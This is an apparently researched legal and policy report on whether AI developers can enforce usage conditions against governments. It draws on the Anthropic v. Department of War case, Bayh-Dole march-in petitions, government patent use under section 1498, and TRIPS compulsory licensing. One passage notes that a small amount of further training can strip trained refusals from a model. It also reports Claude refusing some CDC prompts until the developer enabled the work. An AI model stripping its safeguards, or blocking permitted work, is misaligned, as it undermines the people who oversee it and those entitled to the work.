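# Can AI developers keep conditions on the use of their models when the state claims a public interest?

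## What use conditions are and how a state can get past them

A use condition is a limit that the holder of a technology sets on what a user may do with it. Most companies that build AI models publish a usage policy (also called acceptable use terms) that lists forbidden uses of their models. Many have also made safety commitments, which are public promises about their own conduct, such as not releasing a model above a stated level of risk. Governments also buy these models, and sometimes a government wants to use one in a way the developer has ruled out, such as for surveillance or weapons. It may then argue that the public interest overrides the condition. Patent holders have faced versions of that argument for decades.

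The question became urgent for AI in February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its products or be excluded from defence work, and warned that he might instead force the company to supply them. Anthropic kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

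### Four kinds of control

What a state has to overcome depends on what the holder's control consists of.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 Medical Countermeasures* (2020), a patent gives its holder the exclusive right to make, use, sell and import an invention, typically for twenty years from the application. Anyone else needs the holder's permission and usually pays for it. The right binds even people who never agreed to it, and a court can order infringers to stop.

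It runs out, though, when the holder sells the thing. The printer company Lexmark sold toner cartridges at roughly 20 percent off to customers who signed a contract to use each one only once and to pass the empty cartridge only to Lexmark. It also fitted a microchip that blocked refilling. Other firms bought the empties, got around the chip, and refilled and resold the cartridges. When Lexmark sued for patent infringement, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017) that Lexmark had exhausted its patent rights in each cartridge by selling it, whatever restrictions it had announced. Lexmark could perhaps still enforce the contract against the customers who had signed it, but the refillers had not signed one.

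A seller's contract terms are therefore a weaker kind of control than a patent, and an AI usage policy is mostly a set of contract terms. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers, who make them binding through terms of service or model licences. The policies contained 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited disinformation or misinformation. Only seven named weapons and only seven named surveillance, perhaps the subjects on which a developer is most likely to conflict with a government. Klyman counted policies as sharing a restriction only where the wording was nearly identical, so more developers may have covered those subjects in other words.

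It is doubtful that such terms would hold up well in court. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that a company needs rights in something before it can license it. Copyright probably does not cover model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and without copyright the terms bind at most the people who dealt with the company. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that there is still no settled precedent on copyright in weights and also describes such copyright as unlikely.

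Much of this doubt concerns third parties and people who make copies. A government agency that signs a contract has agreed to its terms, but before signing it can use its bargaining power to refuse terms it doesn't want. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows for such bargaining. It lets the company tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority if the company judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The published policy is therefore a poor guide to what a particular agency has agreed to. Agencies also often get a model through a cloud provider or a contractor, and Klyman found it unclear how far those intermediaries' contracts change the developer's policy.

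A developer can enforce its conditions on a hosted service without going to court. If it keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers only send requests and receive answers, it can watch for forbidden uses and cut a customer off. Anthropic tells its users that it may warn them or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, and it runs safeguards that can block an answer as the model produces it. This is the strongest control a developer has over a user, and it depends on where the model runs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, on the Department of War's systems, Anthropic's role ends with providing the model. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The court called the usage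 policy for that work "a purely contractual limit".

A developer that releases its model's weights is in a similar position towards everybody. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) places models on a spectrum of openness. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of Claude and ChatGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a permissive licence. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but attached an acceptable use policy and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence. Anyone who has downloaded a Llama model can run it without Meta's help, so Meta can enforce its conditions only through the licence.

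Some limits are part of the model itself, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. These refusals can hinder a state agency that has broken no contract. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to enable the agency's work. But *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, notes that a fairly small number of further training examples can remove trained refusals while leaving the model's abilities intact. The agenda makes this point about thieves, but the technique would work equally well for a government that held the weights.

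A developer's promise about its own conduct differs from a use condition because it restricts nobody else. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) reports that most developers of the most advanced models had voluntarily published safety and security protocols, and that bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois sought to require this by law. Unless a statute or contract incorporates the promise, a customer ordinarily has no legal claim under it and the developer can rewrite it. A state that wants the developer to drop such a promise may only have to make it expensive to keep.

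### The routes open to a state

A government that meets an unwelcome condition has six main routes past it:

- License the patent to others, through a march-in right (a US agency's power to require further licences to a patent on an invention made with federal money) or a compulsory licence (a state's permission to use a patent without the owner's consent, for payment).
- Use it and pay: in government use, the state or its contractors use the patent without consent and owe the owner compensation.
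- Order supply, for example by a priority order under the US Defense Production Act, which a firm must accept and fill before its other work.
- Demand different contract terms, such as an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use an AI system for every purpose the law allows.
- Exclude the supplier, for example by a supply chain risk designation, a formal US finding that shuts its products out of certain government systems and contracts.
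- Substitute, by moving to another supplier or another method.

These routes work against different kinds of control. A compulsory licence overrides a right to exclude, but it doesn't stop the developer from switching off a server. An order to supply binds the firm itself and can cover things that no patent does. Excluding a supplier works mainly as a threat, which can move the supplier to change its terms before the state carries it out. If the state does carry it out, it goes without the product it wanted. Substitution requires an adequate alternative but no legal power.

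### Why a model differs from a patented drug

Most of the experience with the patent routes comes from medicine, and the comparison with AI is imperfect because patents require disclosure. An inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, as the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2016) explains, and anyone may use it after the patent expires. A trade secret is information that stays valuable because its owner keeps it from others. When a state licenses a drug patent to a second manufacturer, it lifts a ban on something the manufacturer can, in principle, already do.

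That works for simple drugs. According to *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets*, a patent licence is enough to let another firm make an identical small-molecule drug, even by a different process. To make a complex vaccine, the second firm also needs a suitable plant, people trained to run it, and knowledge of the original process, sometimes including equipment that the first maker designed for itself. A government that licensed only the patent would permit its chosen manufacturer to make the vaccine without giving it the means to do so.

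AI is much further along this scale than the vaccine. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that progress in AI comes much more from better data, heavy spending on computing, management technique and know-how than from inventions that could be defined in a patent application. Companies can patent some AI techniques, but trade secrecy is often the only legal protection for what they own. Licensing all of a developer's patents would therefore not give a state a model to run.

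That value is most concentrated in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of the computing, data and engineering behind a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and whoever obtains the weights can reproduce the model's abilities without repeating the research. A state that obtained them would gain far more than a drug patent could give it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, although the report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

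Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs computing power to run them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) works through a case in which the computing used for training levels off while the computing used to run models grows a hundredfold. In that case, a thief who wanted to use a stolen model as widely as its maker does would pay much more to run it than the maker had paid to train it. A rich state could afford this, but the expense could prevent a poorer one from using the model so widely.

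The district court found that a deployed Claude model is static and does not degrade, and that Anthropic cannot patch it the way companies patch ordinary software. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. A government with a copy could therefore keep using it after a dispute with Anthropic, regardless of the conditions, but it would not have the next model or the people who know how to make one. An order to hand over an existing model is at least easy to state, but an order to keep developing good ones would depend on the cooperation of researchers, who can resign.

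The law may also protect trade secrets more firmly than patents. Musser notes that the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets count as private property under the Takings Clause, which requires the US government to pay for private property it takes for public use. It is less certain whether patents have the same protection. But the clause is mainly about payment, which does little for a developer that objects to a use on principle. Musser also describes the case law on seized secrets as sparse and hard to predict.

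A drug patent can block every maker of the same molecule, but a developer's secrets don't stop anyone from independently building a rival model, which helps the state. Outsiders can even train a cheaper model to imitate the original using only its answers, a method called distillation. Where several companies sell models of similar quality, a state may find it easier to replace a supplier than to coerce one.

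### How a dispute can end

Five outcomes cover most of what can happen once a state and a supplier disagree about a use condition.

| Outcome | What happens to the condition | What happens between supplier and state |
|---|---|---|
| The condition held | The supplier keeps it, and the state stays within it | The state remains a customer |
| It held, but the supplier lost the customer | The supplier keeps it | The state stops buying or shuts the supplier out |
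| The state went round it | The supplier keeps it, but it no longer prevents the use | The state gets what it wanted from another source or by another method |
| The supplier dropped it | The supplier removes or loosens it | The state usually remains a customer, on new terms |
| The state overrode it by law | It stays on paper without effect | The state uses a legal power to take or authorise the use, with or without payment |

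The categories can overlap. A government that drops one supplier normally looks for another, and if the new supplier allows the disputed use, the government has both left the first supplier and avoided its condition. Outcomes can also change over time, as when a supplier refuses for years and then agrees. A condition that survived because a government did not use its powers is weaker evidence that developers can keep conditions than one that survived an attempt to break it.

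A developer can keep its condition, and even win in court, but still lose the government's business. The judge in the Anthropic case ruled for the company on most of its claims but treated the department's freedom to choose its own AI vendor as undisputed. How much such a loss matters depends on what the condition was for. If the developer wanted only to keep its own model out of a use for which it thought the model unfit, it has succeeded even if the government leaves. But if it wanted to prevent the use altogether, a competitor may defeat that aim by accepting the government's terms.

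## March-in petitions since 1980

March-in rights come from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. Before the Act, the federal government generally kept the rights to inventions that contractors made with its money. Congress believed that this left promising inventions unused. A drug company, for example, would be unlikely to pay for clinical trials of a compound from a university laboratory if competitors could immediately copy the finished drug. The Act lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep the patents on what they invent with federal funding. President Reagan extended this policy to contractors of every size in a 1983 memorandum, according to the Congressional Research Service.

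The government keeps a licence to use each of these inventions, or to have a contractor use it on the government's behalf, without paying a royalty. The march-in right lets the agency that funded the research require the owner to license the invention to someone else, such as a generic drug maker, on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. The owner keeps the patent and can still enforce it against everyone who has no licence.

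An agency can march in only if it finds that at least one of four grounds in the statute (35 U.S.C. 203) applies:

- The owner has not taken effective steps towards "practical application" of the invention, or is not expected to take them within a reasonable time.
- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting requirements for public use that federal regulations specify.
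- The owner did not obtain a required promise to manufacture substantially in the United States, or an exclusive licensee has broken such a promise.

Most of the argument has been about practical application, which the Act defines to include making the invention's benefits "available to the public on reasonable terms". Campaigners for cheaper drugs argue that an extreme price is not a reasonable term. Their opponents reply that Congress never meant the Act to control prices, and that an owner achieves practical application by putting the product on the market. Bayh and Dole themselves sided with the opponents in the *Washington Post* in 2002.

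The procedure is slow. As the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) explains, the agency first notifies the owner and may consult informally. If it goes ahead, it gives written notice of its grounds and can then gather evidence and hear testimony in a closed proceeding. An owner who loses can appeal to the US Court of Federal Claims. If the agency relies on practical application or public use, its decision has no effect until all appeals are over, and these can go as far as the Supreme Court.

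### Eleven petitions and no orders

No agency has ever marched in. Anyone may ask an agency to do so, and most requests have gone to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The longest list of requests is *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an advocacy group that campaigns for lower drug prices and filed some of the petitions itself. *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), adds the later decisions on the cancer drug Xtandi.

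| Year | Product | Petitioner's complaint | Outcome and the agency's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Ceprate, CellPro's bone marrow device | A patent suit threatened the only approved device | NIH refused: the patent holder was developing its own product and had not tried to stop sales at once |
| 1999 | Genetic tests (Ventana) | A competitor held the exclusive licence | The Energy Department investigated for 30 months, then the parties settled and Ventana got a licence |
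| 2002 | Lipoprotein test (Berkeley HeartLab) | A conflict of interest had tainted a licensing decision | No march-in |
| 2004 | Norvir, for HIV | The maker had raised the price by 400 percent | NIH refused: patients could get the drug, and pricing was a matter for Congress |
| 2004 | Xalatan, for glaucoma | The US price was two to five times that in other rich countries | NIH refused: patients could get the drug |
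| 2010 | Fabrazyme, for Fabry disease | The maker was rationing the drug | NIH refused: the maker was fixing the problem, and rivals were unlikely to win approval sooner |
| 2012 | Norvir | The US price was higher than in other rich countries | NIH refused: a price difference met none of the four grounds |
| 2016 | Xtandi, for prostate cancer | The average wholesale price was $129,269 a year | NIH refused: sales were rising and there was no sign of a shortage |
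| 2017 | Zinbryta, for multiple sclerosis | KEI wanted the government to use its rights in the patents | No march-in; the drug later left the market over safety problems |
| 2019 | Xtandi (petition to the Army) | Price | Refused |
| 2021 | Xtandi | Price | NIH refused in 2023: the drug was widely available, and marching in would take too long to lower its price |

Published counts differ because they include different things. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service counted six petitions, all to NIH, and thought that no other agency had received one. KEI lists two earlier petitions to the Department of Energy. Those two and the three filed after 2016 bring the total to eleven, which fits GAO's "about a dozen". KEI's full list is longer because it also includes requests that the government use its paid-up licence, for example to help the World Health Organization supply medicines to poor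 countries, and a few cases in which an agency raised the possibility of marching in although no one had petitioned it.

### What patent holders conceded

The CellPro case came closest to the situation Congress had in mind, because enforcing a patent could have taken away a medical product that patients were using. NIH grants had supported the research behind both CellPro's Ceprate system and a competing device. Johns Hopkins University owned patents that covered Ceprate, and CellPro lost an infringement case over them. Ceprate was then the only device of its kind approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On 2 March 1997 CellPro asked NIH to march in. Former senator Birch Bayh was one of the two lawyers behind its petition.

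Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, refused the petition on 1 August. NIH found that Hopkins and its licensees were making reasonable efforts to bring their own device to market. It was also wary of "forced attempts to influence the marketplace for the benefit of a single company", because investors might then avoid federally funded medical technology.

Hopkins did make one concession by not enforcing an injunction against Ceprate while the competing device awaited FDA approval, so patients could keep using Ceprate. Accounts differ on whose decision this was. According to the Congressional Research Service, Hopkins and its licensees had not sought an immediate ban, while KEI writes that NIH did not allow Hopkins to enforce one. NIH had no authority over a court's injunction, so if it influenced Hopkins, it probably did so by persuasion. Hopkins also had its own good reason, because cutting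 off the only approved device would have given NIH a strong case for marching in on health grounds.

CellPro still went bankrupt, and doctors lost a device that some of them preferred. KEI blames NIH's refusal, though losing the patent case probably contributed.

Abbott gave up more over Norvir, a drug whose price it had raised fivefold in December 2003. The following month, a nonprofit called Essential Inventions petitioned NIH, proposing that generic makers pay Abbott a 5 percent royalty and contribute to a research fund. NIH held a public hearing, the only one in any march-in case, at which Bayh testified in support of Abbott, a client of his law firm. Abbott then offered to undo the increase for federal programmes, which according to KEI covered roughly 70 percent of patients on HIV drugs. NIH rejected the petition, calling march-in an "extraordinary remedy" and unsuitable for controlling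 prices. Campaigners petitioned over Norvir's price again in 2012.

The concession in the Fabrazyme case helped patients in Europe more than the American patients who had petitioned. Fabrazyme was the only approved US treatment for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and its maker, Genzyme, could not produce enough. NIH refused the petition in December 2010 but kept monitoring the shortage. According to KEI, NIH then made the patent holder, the Mount Sinai medical school in New York, stop seeking to enforce an injunction against a competing drug in Europe. The competing drug stayed off the US market because Fabrazyme had separate exclusivity there under the Orphan Drug Act. KEI reports that several American patients fell ill during the shortage and that one died.

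In two cases on KEI's list, the government itself wanted wider access to patented technology. In 2001 the Department of Health and Human Services wanted researchers to have access to stem cell lines on which a University of Wisconsin foundation held patents. KEI reports that the department used the possibility of marching in as leverage and secured an open licence. In 2006 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention threatened to march in on patents for a technique called reverse genetics so that other manufacturers could make avian flu vaccine.

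KEI has an interest in showing that the threat of march-in works, and other pressures could explain some of these concessions. Abbott, for example, faced public anger over its price increase as well as a petition. Still, in several cases the holder made concessions while an agency was considering march-in, and a count of refusals leaves them out.

### The argument over price

NIH had earlier tried to influence prices more directly. From 1989, its research agreements with companies included a clause that called for a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public money behind it and the public's health needs. Varmus removed the clause in 1995 because he concluded that it drove companies away from NIH without benefiting the public. Here the government was the one attaching a condition, and it dropped the condition because companies could choose other research partners. This may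 help explain why Varmus worried about investors when he refused CellPro's petition two years later.

Later administrations disagreed about whether price could ever justify marching in. In January 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed to bar agencies from marching in solely because of a company's pricing. It received more than 81,000 comments, many opposing the proposal, and left the provision out of its final rule in March 2023. NIH rejected the last Xtandi petition the same week. According to AAMC's *NIH Declines to ‘March-In’ on Cancer Drug, NIST Releases New Bayh-Dole Regulations*, NIH considered the drug reasonably available because it had treated 200,000 patients over a decade.

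In December 2023 NIST published a draft framework that would have let agencies consider price when judging practical application or a health or safety need. An agency would first ask whether federal money had funded the invention, then whether one of the four grounds applied, and finally whether marching in would serve the purposes of the Act. The draft would not have bound any agency, and it did not define an unreasonable price. Price came up in only two of its eight worked examples, which concerned water purification and respiratory masks in an emergency. None of the three examples about drug development treated price as a reason to march in.

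GAO counted 51,762 comments for or against the draft, and about 91 percent supported it. All 52 comments from universities opposed it. Officials at some agencies that had helped write the draft also disagreed with including price. As of December 2025, NIST had no timeline for finishing the draft. The Trump administration had not rescinded it, according to the American Institute of Physics.

Even a determined government could use march-in to lower the prices of only a few drugs. Most drugs have several patents, and an agency can license only those that came from federally funded work. A generic maker with such a license would still infringe the other patents. GAO describes a study of the 883 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 through 2022. Sixty-eight had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, but only 18, or 2 percent of the 883, disclosed it in all their patents.

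### The action against Harvard

The Commerce Department started the march-in process against Harvard without a petition, through a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to the university's president on 8 August 2025. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) reports that he alleged Harvard had failed to disclose inventions and claim title to them on time, to respect the preference for US industry, and to take effective steps towards practical application.

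*From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB, distinguishes two threats that Lutnick made against Harvard. One was to license Harvard's patents to third parties under the march-in provision. The other was to take title, under a different section of the Act, to inventions that Harvard had not disclosed or claimed in time. Losing title would be worse for Harvard, because it would no longer own the patents. Taking title would also be easier for the government to justify in some ways, since the question would be whether Harvard had met its deadlines, not whether the public lacked anything.

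In a letter, Lutnick gave Harvard until 5 September to list every patent that came from federal funding, with its licensing terms. Patel and Yoon report in *Trump Administration To Investigate Harvard’s Patents* that he did not name any patent that broke the rules. They describe the letter as the first time the White House used patents as leverage in its campaign against universities. The administration had already suspended more than $2 billion of Harvard's research funding, and the two sides were discussing a settlement.

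Specialists doubted that the action had much legal substance. The law firm Quarles pointed out in *March-In Rights Revisited* that universities already report much of the requested information through a federal database, and suggested that the letter might be more symbolic than substantive. The Stanford law professor Lisa Ouellette told Higher Ed Dive that the government had articulated no legal theory. Even Justin Mendoza, a campaigner who strongly supports using march-in to lower drug prices, thought the action looked like an abuse of the Act. Moreover, the march-in power belongs to the agency that funded the research, so the Commerce Department can't itself march in on an invention that NIH paid for.

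The threat seems to have gone no further. GAO reported on 18 February 2026 that agencies had still never exercised march-in rights. The summer 2026 issue of *The Bayh-Dole Bulletin* discussed several other disputes with the administration but did not mention Harvard. Its publisher, the Bayh-Dole Coalition, defends the Act and had urged caution when Lutnick sent his letter. This omission is only weak evidence about the state of the case, but a licence or a seizure of title would have been hard for the group to ignore because it would have been the first in the Act's history.

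### Whether an unused power has any force

Some see march-in as an empty threat. Agencies have had the power for more than 45 years and have never used it. The procedure is long, and the patent moves closer to expiry in the meantime. NIH's parent department cited this problem when it refused the last Xtandi petition, and the same reasoning would apply to many other drugs by the time anyone complained about them. The agency that funded the research also makes the decision, and it wants companies to keep licensing the results. The Congressional Research Service adds that agency officials may hope to work in industry later or may be named as inventors on the patents.

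The other view is that the power works as a deterrent, so that owners behave well enough to keep agencies from using it. Several people told GAO that it was useful leverage for getting inventions to market. Universities evidently take it seriously, since in 29 of their 52 comments on the draft framework they warned that price-based march-in could discourage companies from licensing university inventions. They had reason to exaggerate, and GAO notes that nobody has data on the effects of a march-in order, because no agency has ever issued one.

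The cases give the deterrence view some support where an owner was about to cut off supply, as with CellPro, or where the agency wanted the technology itself, as with the stem cells. They support it less on price. NIH refused every petition about drug prices, and the only price concession in those cases was Abbott's partial retreat over Norvir. Companies had little reason to fear march-in over a high price once NIH had made clear that it was satisfied if patients could buy the drug.

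These petitions provide little evidence that AI developers can keep their use conditions. No petitioner wanted to use an invention for a purpose that its owner had ruled out on principle. The owners were generally happy for people to use their products, and the disputes were about price, quantity or which company would sell them. Such disputes leave room for compromise. Abbott could reduce a price for some customers and keep it for others, but lowering the price wouldn't settle a dispute between the government and a developer that objects to mass surveillance.

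The government's position was different too. In nearly all the petitions, a patient group or competitor asked an agency to act against a university or company that the agency had funded, and the agency stood to lose little by refusing. In a dispute over an AI model's use conditions, the government is the customer and wants the use for its own purposes. The stem cell case is closer to that situation, and there the foundation agreed to a licence without an order. But it is only one case, and the foundation may have had few objections to the research.

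### Whether march-in could reach an AI developer

The government probably could not use march-in rights on the leading AI models. The Act applies only to inventions conceived or first made to work under a federal funding agreement, and private investors have funded most of the work on these models. Selling a finished model to an agency doesn't bring it under the Act, because the company did not invent it during federally funded work.

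An invention made while adapting a model for the government is a harder case because the Act covers only contracts, grants and cooperative agreements for research and development. The Defense Department also pays for prototypes through "other transactions", which are more flexible and fall outside the Act, though the parties can write similar terms into them. Whether march-in could apply to work under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies therefore depends on the form of each agreement and the patent terms the company negotiated.

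Developers could also be exposed through patents they license from universities. GAO found 129,643 US patents applied for from 2000 through 2024 that disclosed federal funding, including 13,720 that involved computer technology. If an AI company held an exclusive licence to one of these patents, the funding agency could in principle require it to share the technique with a competitor. The competitor would still lack the company's model weights, data and engineers. Varmus made a similar point about medicines in 1999, when campaigners wanted the government to share its paid-up licences. He wrote that such a licence "does not provide rights or access to a licensee's final product".

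The four grounds also fit a dispute about forbidden uses poorly. A developer that sells its model widely has presumably achieved practical application, even if it refuses some uses. The government could argue that national security is a safety need, but no court has interpreted the march-in provisions. The public-use ground may fit best. An agency could issue a regulation requiring some public use of an invention, then argue that the developer was not meeting that requirement. The developer could challenge the regulation, and on this ground it could also delay any march-in licence until it had exhausted its appeals.

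The government does not need march-in rights to use a federally funded invention itself, because its paid-up licence already covers that use. The patent's owner therefore cannot use the patent to stop the government from using the invention for a purpose the owner dislikes. If an invention was patented without federal funding, the government can use it under a separate statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498.

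## Compulsory licences and government use of patents

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, a patent owner whose invention the U.S. government uses without permission can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, but cannot stop the use. The statute does not require the government to negotiate, declare an emergency or warn the owner first. The owner's reasons for objecting do not affect the claim, so a company that objected on principle to a weapon built with its invention would have the same claim as one that wanted a higher royalty.

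Congress adopted this rule largely because of the armed forces. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026), the first version, in 1910, gave patent owners a remedy they had often lacked, but it covered only use by the government itself. In 1918 the Supreme Court let a patent owner sue a shipbuilder that was building destroyers for the navy. Within months, Congress amended the law so that the government took over its contractors' liability, and it clarified the wording in 1942. The law now protects a contractor that infringes a patent for the government with the government's authorisation or consent. A standard procurement clause gives that consent in advance for every US patent, so officials can override a patent without knowing it exists.

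Lawyers often explain the rule as eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for public use if it pays. According to the Congressional Research Service (1989), the government takes a licence rather than the patent itself.

The scope of the rule is in dispute. In August 2020 the US Army agreed to buy Moderna's Covid vaccine under a contract that included the standard consent clause, and it eventually paid about $8.2 billion for just over 500 million doses. Arbutus and Genevant, two companies with patents on the technology, sued Moderna anyway. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2026) applied section 1498 only to the roughly six million doses that went directly to government employees. It held that the other 494 million were for the public, which left Moderna liable. Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026) reports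 that Moderna settled for $950 million and will pay up to $1.3 billion more if it loses its appeal on this point.

The Justice Department supports Moderna, arguing that fighting a pandemic was the government's own purpose, whoever received the injections. The patent lawyers' association AIPLA (2026) argues that courts, not the executive, must decide whether a purchase is for the government. Seventeen former judges, officials and scholars defend the district court's ruling in *Amicus of Former Judges, Former Officials, and Academic Scholars*, a brief published by the International Center for Law & Economics. One appeal judge repeatedly asked why the vaccine effort did not qualify as "for the government", according to Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*. The answer matters for contractors that provide services to the public, but a defence or intelligence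 agency that used an invention in its own work would meet either test.

### What the government pays for breaking a software licence

Section 1498 applies the same rule to copyright, and two software cases show what happens when the government breaks a licence limit it had accepted.

In September 2013 the Defense Department licensed TETRA, a program for combining medical records from different databases. The licence covered 64 processor cores and 50 user seats, and it forbade copying except for one backup. The government had to track its own compliance because switching on the program's monitoring features would have created a security risk on its networks. Its contractor then made thousands of unauthorised copies. While the government and the developer, 4DD, were negotiating over the excess, an official ordered the deletion of all the copies at one test centre. 4DD sued for copyright infringement,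 and the trial court found that the government had exceeded the licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 seats.

The figures in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. US* (2026) are detailed enough to compare what the developer could have charged with what the court awarded:

| Basis | Excess cores | Excess seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in the signed licence ($10,447 a core, $3,337 a seat) | $3,033 million | $572 million | $3,605 million |
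| Catalogue prices before volume discounts ($24,000 a core, $6,000 a seat) | $6,968 million | $1,029 million | $7,997 million |
| Trial court's award | | | $12.7 million |

The award was about a third of one percent of the total at the licence's prices. Even if all of it had been for cores, it would have come to $44 a core. The trial court based this figure on the deal it thought the parties would have struck just before the infringement began. It concluded that the government would have had more bargaining power, since the program had brought the government little value, had no record of profit and faced a cheaper rival.

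In July 2026 the appeals court approved this general method but vacated part of the award, because the trial judge had made a legal error in the use of hindsight and had added a sum that did not compensate for any loss. The final figure is therefore not settled. Lyskawa (2026), in *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award*, reports that 4DD has asked the full court to rehear the case.

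In the second case, the US Navy had agreed to use a tracking application that would cap how many people could use a program at once. The application failed to do so, and the program became accessible on some 429,000 computers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Affirms COFC Decision Limiting Infringement Damages*, the developer asked for a fee for every copy, $85.9 million in total, but the courts allowed payment only for copies that people had used.

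Both developers could still claim money, but they lost control over the copying. An AI developer with a moral objection would fare worse. The imagined negotiation assumes a willing seller, so a company that would have refused a use at any price would still receive roughly what a willing company would have charged. It might also have trouble finding out about the use. 4DD depended on the government to count the copies it had made, and the district court found that Anthropic cannot see what the Department of War does with Claude on the department's systems.

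It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, so the copyright rule may not apply to them. If it does not, a developer would probably have to sue for breach of contract, and the Court of Federal Claims would ordinarily award money for that too.

### The limits in Article 31

States other than the US have their own laws on compulsory licences, but a common treaty limits them. TRIPS is the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and its Article 31 covers both licences to private companies and use by governments. The main conditions, the first two of which appear in IPPT's *Article 31*, an online copy of the treaty text, are these:

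- The state must consider each authorisation on its individual merits.
- The would-be user must first have tried for a reasonable time to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms. A state can waive this in a national emergency, in other cases of extreme urgency, or for public non-commercial use.
- The scope and duration must match the purpose of the authorisation. For semiconductor technology, the only permissible purposes are public non-commercial use and correcting anti-competitive conduct.
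- The licence can't be exclusive, so the owner may go on using the invention and licensing it to others.
- The licensee must supply mainly the domestic market. A later amendment, Article 31bis, relaxes this for medicines going to countries that cannot make their own.
- The owner must receive adequate remuneration that reflects the economic value of the authorisation, and must be able to have a court or a higher authority review both the licence and the payment.

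Article 31 does not list the grounds on which a state may act. In the Doha Declaration of November 2001, the WTO's members confirmed that each of them could choose its own. The state also decides who may use the invention, for what purpose and for how long. The owner can negotiate before the licence is granted and appeal afterwards. Article 31's rule about purpose holds the licensee to the purpose the state has chosen, so it does not protect an owner's use condition if the owner objects to that purpose.

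A separate article of TRIPS allows members to set the agreement aside to protect essential security interests during war or another emergency in international relations. A state in a dispute over military technology might therefore not need to satisfy Article 31.

### Three technologies the US government wanted

*Aircraft, 1917.* As the US prepared to enter the First World War, two companies, Wright-Martin and Curtiss, controlled the most important aircraft patents. Wright-Martin wanted a 5 percent royalty from other manufacturers. On 23 March 1917 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal body, proposed that the industry pool its patents for a royalty of 1.25 percent. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the committee offered large orders for aeroplanes and threatened to condemn the patents (take them by compulsory purchase). Both companies agreed in June and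 received contracts worth millions of dollars.

The pool began on 24 July and soon held nearly 200 patents. According to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, the government no longer had to negotiate over each patent or fight long cases in the Court of Claims. The pool lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department forced it to close for violating competition law.

It is less clear that the patents had been an obstacle. *Patent Wars Sidebar* reports that manufacturers had repeatedly told the government they could fill larger wartime orders. A 5 percent fee was also normal for the time, and the military was paying 18 percent on machine guns. On this view, the government used the emergency to get a better price. Either way, the owners gave up money and the power to exclude rivals. They did not have to give up a condition against use in the war, because they had never tried to impose one.

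Congress left private patent owners much less room in atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Owners of other patents could not enforce them against use in either field. For other uses of atomic energy, the Atomic Energy Commission could declare a patent to be affected with the public interest, then use it or license it to others at a royalty the commission set.

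To encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations, Congress passed an act in 1954 that allowed ordinary patents on the production of nuclear material and on civilian uses. It kept compulsory licensing for important civilian patents from the act's first five years, a period that Congress later extended several times. The ban on weapons patents is still law.

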